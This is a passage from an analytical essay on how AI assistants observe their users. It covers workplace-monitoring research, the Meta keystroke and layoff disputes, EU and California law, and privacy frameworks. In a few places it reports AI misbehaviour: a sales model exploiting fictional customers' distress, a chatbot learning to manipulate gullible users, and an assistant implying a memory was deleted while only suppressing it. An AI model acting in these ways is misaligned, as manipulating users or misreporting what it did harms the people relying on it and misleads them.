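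The result for rule-breaking is the hardest to interpret. People who resent being watched may retaliate by working less or wasting the company's resources. Employers may also monitor more closely where workers already break the rules. Only one of the rule-breaking studies took place in a laboratory, so the average can't show which explanation is right.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. The final version, in *Personnel Psychology*, combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did find more stress, whatever form the monitoring took. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had drawn on separate ones.

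### What makes monitoring better or worse

Ravid and colleagues report that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Stress rose regardless, so openness may reduce resentment of monitoring without making it much less stressful. Monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance.

There is very little evidence about monitoring meant to help the person being observed, which is the purpose most relevant to a personal assistant. Siegel and colleagues wanted to test whether monitoring does less harm when workers see it as serving their own development, but too few studies had measured stress or job satisfaction under those conditions. Across the two that had measured performance, the average correlation between monitoring and performance was zero, with a wide margin of error.

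Feedback seemed to make monitoring more unpleasant. Monitoring's correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.10 when it didn't. For stress, the figures were 0.27 and −0.02. A correlation of 0.27 would put about 61% of monitored workers above the median for stress, compared with 39% of unmonitored workers. Performance was at most slightly better with feedback, and the difference could be due to chance.

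These figures look like bad news for any assistant that comments on what it observes, though they compare different studies, and the workplaces that gave feedback may also have been stricter in other ways. Reporting results to someone seemed to help in the goal-tracking studies that Harkin and colleagues reviewed, but the people being tracked in those studies usually had the most to gain from it.

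Monitoring was also more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction when workers had performance targets (a correlation of −0.25, compared with −0.08 without targets). Targets made no difference to performance on average.

Monitoring had no relationship with stress in laboratory studies (0.00) but a modest one in real workplaces (0.16). In one laboratory experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from doing a job they depend on for income. The difference in results may mean that monitoring is stressful mainly because of what an employer can do with the information. Many of the workplace studies relied on employees' reports, so it may instead be that stressed employees notice monitoring more.

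Researchers could test the first explanation by giving workers the same software coaching and telling a random half that their manager would also see their scores. If only that half became more stressed, the problem would be the manager's access rather than the observation or the coaching. Newer experiments would also be useful because half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' review date from 2009 or earlier, long before employers had AI that could judge tone of voice.

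### Cameras, call centers and headsets

Fatigue cameras in trucks are probably the easiest kind of monitoring to defend. At the Australian freight company described earlier, drowsy episodes fell most when both the driver and the company received the alerts, so the company's access probably helped. But if the company also used the alerts to decide whose contract to renew, drivers would have a reason to hide their tiredness or avoid reporting a bad night.

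In 2019, The New York Times described how the insurer MetLife used a program called Cogito to monitor call-center agents' calls. The program showed agents a heart icon to prompt them to sound more empathetic, and it notified their supervisor if they minimized its window. Ignoring a bad suggestion from Cogito was riskier than ignoring one from a private coach. The EU now bans most software that infers workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

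Burger King's Patty, an AI chatbot in employees' headsets, both helps workers and grades them. Knowable Magazine reports that it alerts them when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". The soda warning helps whoever hears it, but a count of missed thank-yous could be either a private reminder for the cashier or a number that a manager brings up when assigning shifts. Patty is too new for the meta-analyses to have measured its effects.

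A cashier who wanted to know whether Patty was a coach or an inspector would therefore learn little from a list of what it records, and more from knowing who receives the counts, how long the company keeps them and whether they can affect pay.

### Function creep

*Function creep* is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was gathered for. A well-documented case occurred at a Nuremberg service center of the clothing company H&M, where managers held "welcome back" talks with employees returning from vacation or sick leave. Managers recorded details from many of these talks, including symptoms and diagnoses, as well as what they had heard about family problems and religious beliefs in casual conversations. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes.

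Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020 after finding that the company had used notes from conversations with employees to build profiles of them and make decisions about their jobs. The notes had come to light in 2019, when a configuration error made them accessible across the company for several hours. No sensor was involved, and each conversation may have seemed kind at the time. An employee who explained why she had been ill had no reason to think that her explanation would go into a personnel file.

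Meta had a similar problem with access in 2026, though nobody has shown that it repurposed the data. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' computer use, including keystrokes and mouse movements. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the aim was to teach AI models routine skills such as using dropdown menus. Meta said the data was "not used for any other purpose", as quoted in Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026).

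Employees worried that the program would also capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against it. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported on June 22, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had paused the program.

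Meta says it would make participation optional if the program returned. It hasn't explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it trained any models on that data. A promise about how data will be used is hard to rely on when so many people can open the files, because all of them have to keep it.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In April 2026, Meta announced the program to staff and said it would cut about 8,000 jobs, around 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six anonymous employees sued on July 13, alleging that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off and that this disproportionately harmed people on medical, parental or family leave.

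*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes the systems named in the complaint, including an internal AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. The complaint also describes productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content, browser history and email.

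The workers suing Meta allege that many of its scores couldn't build up while someone was on leave, and that Meta didn't correct for this, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. Suppose two employees each complete 10 tasks per week worked, but one is on leave for six weeks of a 13-week period. That employee finishes 70 tasks and the other finishes 130. A system that compares totals will rate the employee who took leave 46% lower, while one that compares tasks per week worked will rate them the same.

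Meta denies that AI made any of the decisions. Linh Doan, one of its HR directors, stated in a court declaration that human managers chose people using neutral criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure and skills, and that Meta selected none of the 26 because of leave or disability. The denial doesn't fully settle whether software influenced the decisions, because a manager can rely on a performance rating without knowing whether software helped produce it. That possibility is a reason to examine the ratings, but it isn't evidence that they were biased.

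The court has not found that Meta did what the employees allege. In July, Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs but accepted that the case raised "serious questions". According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Orrick thought arbitration, a private alternative to court, could later compensate people for most harms, such as lost pay and health insurance, but not for lost immigration status. Four of the employees held visas sponsored by Meta and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

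At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said the evidence so far didn't persuade him that the employees were likely to win, and that they probably wouldn't get an order preserving their jobs. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the employees could still ask in arbitration for an independent audit of the layoffs.

The employees' problem with evidence is similar to the one Ines has with her assistant. They know their own results but can't see how Meta treated everyone else. *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Orrick as saying "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Arbitration is also confidential, so even an employee who proved that a system was biased might be unable to tell colleagues who had lost their jobs in the same way.

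The lawsuit is separate from the program that recorded keystrokes for AI training. The complaint mentions keystrokes, but there is no public evidence that Meta used the training program's recordings to select employees for layoffs.

### Performing for the machine

Many jobs required workers to display emotions long before software could score those displays. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this *emotional labor* in a 1983 book about flight attendants and bill collectors. A program that counts the word "welcome" can't tell a warm welcome from a sarcastic one, as a passenger usually can. A program that analyzes tone may still reward workers for sounding the way its developers expect empathy to sound.

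A customer service agent can raise their empathy score by learning which tone the software rates highly, without becoming more helpful. Someone who is naturally quiet or speaks with an unfamiliar accent may have to work harder for the same score. A manager who sees empathy scores rise may conclude that customers are happier. To find out, the company would have to check something the software doesn't score, such as whether customers still had the problem a week later.

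People can also respond to monitoring by saying less. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, so some people were apparently avoiding harmless activity because of how it might look. Government surveillance differs from an employer's, but an employee who might lose a job over a message has a more immediate reason for caution.

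An assistant that observes more can learn less about its user, because people censor themselves when they think they are being watched. If Ines trusts an assistant that sees only their chat, she may tell it about her father's illness. If she thinks her employer can read everything on her computer, she may ask only for "a polite email requesting Friday off". The second assistant has access to her calendar and keystrokes but lacks the most important fact, that her father is ill.

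Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) describes a possible remedy from Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at Qualtrics. Granger distinguishes monitoring, which is often secret and can lead to punishment, from "listening", in which employers tell staff what they collect and look only at overall themes. This is sensible advice, though Qualtrics sells software for surveying employees. The approach also relies on the employer to keep individual comments out of the results, and in a team of four, even a theme such as "concern about parental leave" might identify the person who raised it.

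### Agreeing when refusal is expensive

When an employee asked about opting out of Meta's recording program, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that this wasn't possible on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), citing The Verge. An employer can get much the same result by offering an opt-out that few employees feel able to use.

Suppose monitoring would do Ines 5 points of harm through lost privacy, while losing her job would do 200. If she thinks refusing carries a 5% risk of losing the job, the expected harm of refusing is 10 points, so she agrees to be monitored. Her agreement shows only that she expects monitoring to hurt her less than refusing would. For a colleague whose visa depends on the job, losing it might do 600 points of harm. At the same 5% risk, that colleague would accept any monitoring that did less than 30 points of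 harm.

This can happen even if the employer never threatens anyone. To prevent it, the employer would have to convince employees that refusing was safe, for example by not letting managers see who had opted out. Even a pause button may not be enough, because an employee may worry about how frequent pauses will look.

People also sign away some of their protection before any dispute arises. The 26 Meta employees had accepted arbitration as a condition of employment, according to *Meta Faces Novel Suit for Allegedly Using AI Systems to Fire Workers* (2026). They could hardly have known then that they would later want to challenge an AI system in open court.

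### An assistant people can leave

We can learn little about personal assistants from the finding that monitoring doesn't improve performance at work. The studies mostly measured output that employers wanted, whereas Ines can ask her assistant to help her sleep better or stop working at six. She can also ignore its advice without risking her income. If the added stress of being monitored comes mainly from fear of what the employer will do, people using a personal assistant may not feel it, but nobody has established that this fear is the main cause.

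The risk of misreading missing data readily applies to AI assistants too. If Ines leaves her watch on the bedside table for a week, an assistant could conclude that she has stopped exercising, much as Meta's systems allegedly treated people on leave as unproductive. Function creep is also a risk, since a provider can find new uses for old records just as an employer can. People may also perform for an assistant whose good opinion they want, although we can't tell from the workplace studies how common that is.

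Being able to leave protects Ines only while leaving is easy. If switching to another assistant would set her back 1 point and she stays, she probably thinks this one harms her by less than that. After five years of stored memories, switching might set her back 20 points, so she might stay even if she thought the assistant was doing her much more harm. Being able to leave doesn't protect her brother, whom her glasses record at lunch, because he never subscribed.

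Some assistants also belong to the employer. If Ines writes her email on a work computer with an assistant her company provides, it may be as helpful as her own and remember her father's illness just as well. But the company might be able to read that memory, and she couldn't change jobs as easily as she could change apps.

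## What limits do laws and AI companies set today?

In the European Union, an employer may not use software to infer from Ines's voice that she is upset, but the company that provides her own assistant often may. The strictest rules cover workplaces and schools, where people can't easily refuse. At home, Ines relies mainly on data-protection law, a general ban on harmful manipulation and the provider's own promises. A company can collect information, draw inferences from it, store it, use it to influence someone and pass it on, and most of these rules restrict only some of those actions.

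### Collecting, storing and passing on

The GDPR applies to all personal data, including a company's guesses about an identifiable person. Under its *purpose limitation* principle, a company must collect data for a specific, stated purpose and may not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. If Ines connects her calendar so her assistant can find a free afternoon, the provider can't simply start using her hospital appointments to choose ads. *Data minimization* means handling only the data needed for that purpose, and *storage limitation* means not keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

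How much these principles protect her depends on how broadly the provider describes its purpose. Scheduling meetings doesn't require sleep data, but a provider could cite "personal help throughout your day" to justify collecting almost anything. A regulator might reject a purpose that vague.

Under the GDPR, a company may not process sensitive data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Data that allows someone to infer these facts can also count as sensitive. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's top court held that publishing a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation and therefore involved sensitive data. If Ines tells her assistant about her father's illness, the sensitive data is about him, and her consent doesn't obviously cover it.

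Passing data to another company also requires a legal basis, and the recipient has to follow the same principles. People can ask for a copy of their data, which is how researchers obtained the ChatGPT memories described earlier.

California's main privacy law also treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. People can already ask a business to delete information it collected directly from them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a new law, SB 923, that will extend this right to information the business collected about them in other ways.

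### Inferring emotions at work and school

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interprets it as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm.

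The table applies the guidelines to some common cases.

| Use of AI | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A call center tracks its agents' anger from their voices | Yes |
| A call center tracks its customers' anger from their voices | No |
| An agent uses emotion recognition for training, and the results can't affect their job | No |
| A system detects a truck driver's fatigue | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
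| An employer looks for signs of burnout in employees' faces | Yes |
| An employer infers employees' moods from their typing rhythm | Yes |
| An employer infers employees' moods only from the words they write | No |
| A person chooses a language app that reads emotions | No |
| A school requires students to use the same app | Yes |

Under the medical exception, an employer can use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, but not to monitor stress or well-being in general. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, not theft or fraud. An employer could measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the same readings to judge their performance.

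The European Commission therefore reads the ban as excluding emotion inference from text alone, but its guidelines aren't binding, and a court could disagree. Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" without mentioning biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric requirement from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

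This exclusion matters because words can reveal more than a voice does, as El-Tawil and colleagues found. The ban would not stop an employer in the EU from getting the more accurate reading from words, though the GDPR would still apply.

Outside work and education, the AI Act classes biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings extra duties. People must also be told when a system is reading their emotions. But the EU amended the Act in 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The law firm Cooley says the amendment took effect on July 27.

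The amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these bans start on December 2, 2026. The earlier bans on emotion inference and manipulation remain in force.

### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law does not specify an effective date. California laws generally take effect on January 1 of the following year, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg gives January 1, 2027, as the date for this one.

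The final text of *AB 1883* (CalMatters, 2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data, which it defines as information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system. An employer that issued wristbands to read the electrical activity behind hand movements might therefore violate the ban, even if it wasn't trying to infer emotions.

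Unlike the EU ban, AB 1883 isn't limited to systems that use biometric data. It defines surveillance tools to include any system that collects employees' communications, so it appears to cover software that infers moods from the words in emails. It might even cover an employer's chatbot that detects that an employee is upset and answers more gently, since the law has no exception for inferences meant to help.

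AB 1883 doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", but it's unclear whether this lets employers infer emotions for safety reasons or only keeps ordinary safety tools legal. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version allowed safety tools only if their AI didn't infer emotional states. The legislature later dropped that condition, which supports the first reading, but a court may have to decide.

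AB 1883 also exempts some work on aircraft, national security, defense and space, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and can also seek court orders and punitive damages. The text doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company monitored 2,000 employees, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if each employee counted as one violation, or $250 million if each employee counted separately for each of 250 working days.

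The original bill would also have restricted facial recognition, gait analysis and inferences about matters such as religion and disability, and it explicitly allowed employees to sue. The legislature removed these provisions, although the final text still refers to employees recovering the penalty.

California also restricted how employers can use the results of monitoring. Under SB 947, they may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or fire someone. The restriction starts on July 1, 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. A law like this wouldn't settle a case like the one over Meta's layoffs, because Meta says human managers made the decisions.

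### Using information to influence people

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI, at home as well as at work. To break it, a company has to provide or use an AI system that meets three conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
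- That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The law can apply even if nobody at the company intended the harm. The European Commission gives the example of an assistant that learns manipulative techniques because they win approval from the people rating its answers. The simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage gullible users in much the same way. A company has a better defense if the manipulation was incidental and the company took reasonable steps to prevent serious harm.

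The ban also covers personalized manipulation. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider its effect on a specific person when the manipulation is closely tailored to that person. Otherwise, a company could defend an offer made only to exhausted people by showing that most people would have refused it.

The main obstacle is the requirement that the harm be significant, which depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. Psychological harm can count even if it builds up slowly. One example in the guidelines is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behavior. The insurance company that pitched its bad policy to tired users might break the ban if the policy cost them their savings, but probably not if it cost them €10.

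Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, if the systems distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's examples of such situations include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, but not tiredness or loneliness.

A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

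EU consumer law can apply to sales that do less damage. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company may not exploit a specific misfortune that it knows is serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Accurate information can also be misleading if its presentation distorts someone's decision, so a company can't always defend a badly timed offer by showing that it was accurate.

### What the companies promise

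OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta let users delete at least some of what their assistants remember. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also offer temporary or incognito chats that don't add to memory. These controls mostly limit what information is stored and how it is used later.

The companies set different limits on sensitive information. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember such information unless the user asks. When Google introduced its Personal Intelligence feature in January 2026, it said it aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if asked. Meta promised in October 2025 not to use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads, but that promise doesn't stop its assistant from remembering them.

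Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules for how their models should influence people. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant. It is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. Businesses can customize Claude, but they can't have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example by creating false urgency.

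OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from pursuing an agenda of their own by manipulating users psychologically or hiding relevant facts. Under a section added in October 2025, they should also support users' relationships with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude when people turn to it for emotional support.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework deals with manipulation on a much larger scale. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for models so persuasive that someone could misuse them to change many people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. An assistant that pressed Ines to buy a pension would fall far below that threshold.

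### Promises and practice

Dash and colleagues found health details in many users' saved memories, and users had asked for very few of the memories saved about them. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's rule on sensitive memories. OpenAI may have improved since then, but a new study would have to test its newer profiles.

In Jiang and colleagues' test of sales assistants, two of OpenAI's newer models followed the company's rules, while the newest Gemini model exploited customers' distress and money trouble. The customers were fictional, so the result doesn't show that Google broke the law.

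The best evidence on whether Claude meets Anthropic's published standards comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that Claude's replies could severely distort the user's view of reality in a small share of conversations. This shows that a model can fall short of its published standards, but it doesn't measure manipulation, because Claude was often confirming what users already believed instead of pursuing a goal of its own.

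Researchers could check Meta's promise about sensitive topics without access to its systems. They could create matched accounts, use half to discuss a health problem with Meta's AI and half to discuss gardening, and compare the ads each group received. If the first group received more ads for treatments, the researchers would still need to rule out other causes, such as web browsing linked to the accounts.

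### A suggestion on a lonely evening

Suppose Ines types to her assistant most evenings. It infers from remarks such as "nobody's around again this weekend" that she is lonely, and stores a note that Sundays are hardest for her. It then waits until Sunday evening, when it might suggest calling her brother or offer her a paid companion with a soothing voice.

| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions | No. She isn't at work or school, and the assistant used only her words. |
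| EU rules on high-risk emotion recognition | No, unless the assistant also uses her voice or typing rhythm. |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Probably only if her age, a disability or her social or economic situation makes her vulnerable. |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Only if the assistant seriously impairs her decision and significant harm is likely. |
| GDPR | Yes, to the inference, the note and the timing. |
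| EU consumer law | Possibly to the paid offer, but not to the suggestion that she call her brother. |
| AB 1883 | No, unless her employer uses the assistant on its staff. |
| California's companion chatbot laws | Only if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot, with the strongest protection for minors. |

One offer of a cheap subscription would probably not break the manipulation ban. If the assistant made similar offers every Sunday for a year and discouraged Ines from seeing other people, the case for a violation would be much stronger. But a regulator would still need evidence that the assistant had caused the harm, and her isolation might have begun before she used it.

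The GDPR applies earlier, because nobody has to prove that Ines was harmed. The provider needs a legal basis for the inference and has to tell her what it uses her data for. If she confided in the assistant to get support, the provider would struggle to argue that timing sales pitches was a compatible purpose. She can also object to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the provider then has to stop.

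It's less clear whether the note about her loneliness is sensitive data. "Ines is often lonely on Sundays" may not qualify, because loneliness isn't an illness. "Ines seems depressed" almost certainly would, because it concerns her mental health. A provider could avoid the second wording and still act on much the same information, so regulators would need to consider what the note reveals as well as its wording.

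California has focused on chatbots designed for companionship. The Governor of California's 2025 announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, describes rules on responding to suicide and self-harm. According to WilmerHale, SB 1119, signed in September 2026, adds independent child safety audits and lets children sue if they suffer actual harm. These laws may offer little to an adult using a general-purpose assistant.

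Of the companies' own rules, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fit this case best. Both would favor suggesting that she call her brother, and pressing a lonely person to buy a companion would be hard to reconcile with either. But these rules govern what the model does, and a separate system could choose Sunday evening for an ad without involving the model.

If Ines worked in California and used the same assistant through her employer, AB 1883 could apply from January 1, 2027. The inference alone might then break the law, even if the assistant only suggested that she call her brother.

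## What limits should an aligned assistant hold?

Even a provider that obeys every current law must decide how much its assistant should know about Ines. Suppose it wants the assistant to be aligned with her, meaning that the assistant acts in her interests as she would judge them on reflection. The provider could have the assistant observe less, send information only where it belongs, owe her loyalty, or let her decide what it observes. All four approaches have serious defenders, but each fails in some cases.

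### Observe only what the task needs

*Minimization* applies the GDPR's data minimization principle to each task the assistant does. To write Ines's email asking for Friday off, it needs her request and perhaps her calendar, but not her pulse. If the assistant doesn't collect data, nobody can steal it, demand it in court or use it to time a sales pitch. Minimization is also easy to check, because a reviewer can see which channels are open without reading any chats.

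An assistant can follow this rule and still know its user fairly well. Ding and colleagues, who want agents to sense and support a person's state, argue that such an agent needs a model the person can correct, covering only what matters for an agreed purpose, rather than a digital replica of the whole person.

Limits are hard to set because nobody knows in advance what information a task will need. An assistant that opened only Ines's work calendar would miss the hospital appointment, even if it ran on a better model. One that discarded each day's data couldn't notice that she hasn't called her brother since spring.

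### Send information only where it belongs

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of *contextual integrity* in 2004. *Say Something Else* (2026) summarizes it as the view that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately within a social setting, given the roles and expectations of the people there. To judge a flow, we ask who is involved, what kind of information is shared, and on what terms.

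Ines's assistant can put her father's diagnosis on a hospital form, but the diagnosis would be out of place in the email to her manager, where "a family appointment" would be enough. A fixed list of secret facts would get one of these cases wrong. Contextual integrity also protects her father, who never agreed to any assistant's terms of service.

The theory suits assistants because they work across so many settings. Bogen points out that someone may use the same tool to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget, and may later have it negotiate with a life insurance company. Ines's doctor, accountant and manager each know part of her life, and they don't share what they know with one another.

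But people disagree about what the norms are. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged messages written by AI agents. Two people who judged the same message agreed on whether it leaked sensitive information 78.4% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Norms can also be unfair or missing. If managers in Ines's office routinely ask for medical details, an assistant that followed local custom would hand them over. There is no settled custom yet for what an assistant in a pair of glasses may do with a conversation at lunch.

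### Owe the user loyalty

The law professor Jack Balkin compares companies that collect users' data to doctors and lawyers. People tell doctors and lawyers things they tell nobody else. Few patients wish their doctor knew less about them, but they don't want the doctor to use that knowledge against them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), Balkin defines an *information fiduciary* as someone who takes on special duties because of their relationship with another person. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) argues that the law should treat these companies as information fiduciaries because people depend on them and are vulnerable to them.

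By this reasoning, Ines's assistant may observe a great deal, as long as its duties grow with what it knows. Hartzog (2023) similarly told the US Senate that lawmakers should demand more loyalty, care and confidentiality from language models the more exposed people are to them.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) lists four duties for companies that build assistants: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of the company and third parties. Care means making competent, informed decisions. This can require learning more about the user, so care can conflict with minimization.

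Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, applies these ideas to chatbot design. If a user asks about small-business loans and the company behind the chatbot has taken money from payday lenders, the chatbot would have to disclose this. If the conflict were serious enough, it might decline to answer. Erickson accepts that a tool can't owe anyone a duty, and so places the duty on the company. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives examples of disloyalty that Ines might never notice, such as using her confidential information for personalized marketing or to train new models.

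The best-known critics of the information fiduciary model are Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. In a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they write that the model would solve only a small fraction of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining fiduciary law, or both. A company that earns commission on pensions can't put both Ines and its shareholders first when their interests conflict.

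Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices also make money under such duties. That is a fair answer to the claim that loyalty is impossible, but most doctors don't depend on advertisers. It is also unclear what the duty would require. Richards and Hartzog (2022) support it in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, but concede that nobody can evaluate it without knowing this.

### Let the user open and close channels

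Talebirad and colleagues would leave the decision to the user. Ines might start by typing a few notes, connect her calendar if the resulting plans are good, and disconnect it if the assistant embarrasses her. Only Ines knows what her privacy is worth to her, so she is better placed than a regulator or an engineer to decide whether to open a channel.

Talebirad and colleagues distinguish two ways an assistant's access can grow. Expansion is *cooperative* if it stays under the user's control and improves reflective benefit, and *extractive* if access or engagement grows without that improvement. If Ines connects her watch and her evenings become less rushed, the expansion is cooperative. If she connects it to keep a streak going and only ends up chatting more, it is extractive, even if she enjoys the chats.

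This distinction is useful but hard to apply before Ines shares her data, because she learns about the benefit only afterward. She could get around this by opening a channel for a month, deciding beforehand what improvement she expects, and having the channel close automatically unless she renews it. The distinction also doesn't cover every case. If the provider switched on her watch without asking and she slept better as a result, the change would be neither cooperative nor extractive.

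Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. Talebirad and colleagues cite a study lasting several weeks in which people who told a chatbot more about their situation got more specific suggestions. Bad suggestions discouraged some from continuing. Some were also reluctant to criticize the chatbot, which is a problem for a system that relies on users' corrections.

Their trial is much weaker evidence. One member of the team used the Organizm prototype for six months, adding a calendar, a list of deadlines, regular reviews and a finance channel, each for a stated purpose. When the user corrected a budget that left out a recurring expense, the correction carried over into later plans. So the method can work for a motivated person who helped invent it, keeps the files and has no company profiting from the data. The trial had no comparison group, no wearables and no continuous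 recording, and the published account describes opening channels but not closing them. Talebirad and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show what caused the changes or whether other people would behave the same way.

### Limits that someone could check

A tester can't measure loyalty directly, but can check whether an assistant keeps to more specific limits.

| Limit | Example | Main cost | Tested? |
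|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for each inference | The watch may show that Ines is tired, but the assistant may not infer depression | Many more questions for her to answer | Only indirectly, by counting unwanted disclosures |
| Expiry dates | A note about her father's illness disappears after 90 days unless she renews it | The assistant forgets things she still needs | Proposed, not tested |
| Visible record of use | Ines can see which data shaped an answer | The record is itself a private diary | Proposed, not tested |
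| Mode without sensing | She gets the same service without her pulse | Less tailored help | Only as a comparison in experiments |
| No use of vulnerability to time or frame a request | The assistant never waits for a bad night to sell an upgrade | Lost sales for the provider | Yes, with invented customers |
| Local processing | Her phone analyzes her sleep and sends nothing out | Weaker models, and more to lose with the phone | Technically feasible, but untested as protection against influence |

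Requiring permission for each inference is the hardest of these limits to enforce. In Talebirad and colleagues' version, permission to access raw brain signals wouldn't include permission to decode inner speech. A provider can keep a forbidden conclusion out of a model's memory and answers, but it can't easily stop the model from reaching that conclusion internally while working on something else.

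Expiry dates work only if the data is actually deleted. Talebirad and colleagues say that withdrawing access should also affect summaries, backups and queued actions. Bogen's team found that deletion controls behaved unpredictably. Sometimes a request deleted the memory, but at other times the assistant suggested that the memory was gone and revealed only when pressed that it was suppressing the information. One reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and couldn't, so it may not be common.

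Wei and colleagues propose that assistants with body sensors display a persistent sign showing when they have physiological data and when they use them to adapt their replies. The sign should describe the data instead of stating an uncertain guess such as "you are anxious". Switching off sensing should remove both the signals and the instructions to act on them, because an assistant that kept the instructions might keep guessing. A log would record which signals and instructions were active, so that outsiders could check.

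The wording of the timing rule matters a lot. In the earlier insurance example, each buyer of a bad policy loses 20 points, and tired people are much more likely to accept it. The table shows the average user's loss if the company may use tiredness however it likes, must ignore it, or may use it only to hold back an offer.

| Cost of a pitch to the company | Free use | Must ignore it | May only hold back |
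|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

When a pitch costs 1 point, forcing the company to ignore tiredness makes users worse off, because the company goes back to pitching to everyone. A rule that lets the assistant use knowledge of a weakness to withhold an offer, but never to make one, does at least as well as the other rules in every row. The assistant would have to keep sensing tiredness to follow this rule, so minimization would exclude the option that protects users best. The rule should also cover requests for more data. An assistant that asks a lonely user for microphone access on a Sunday evening is exploiting the loneliness, just as it would be if it sold them a subscription.

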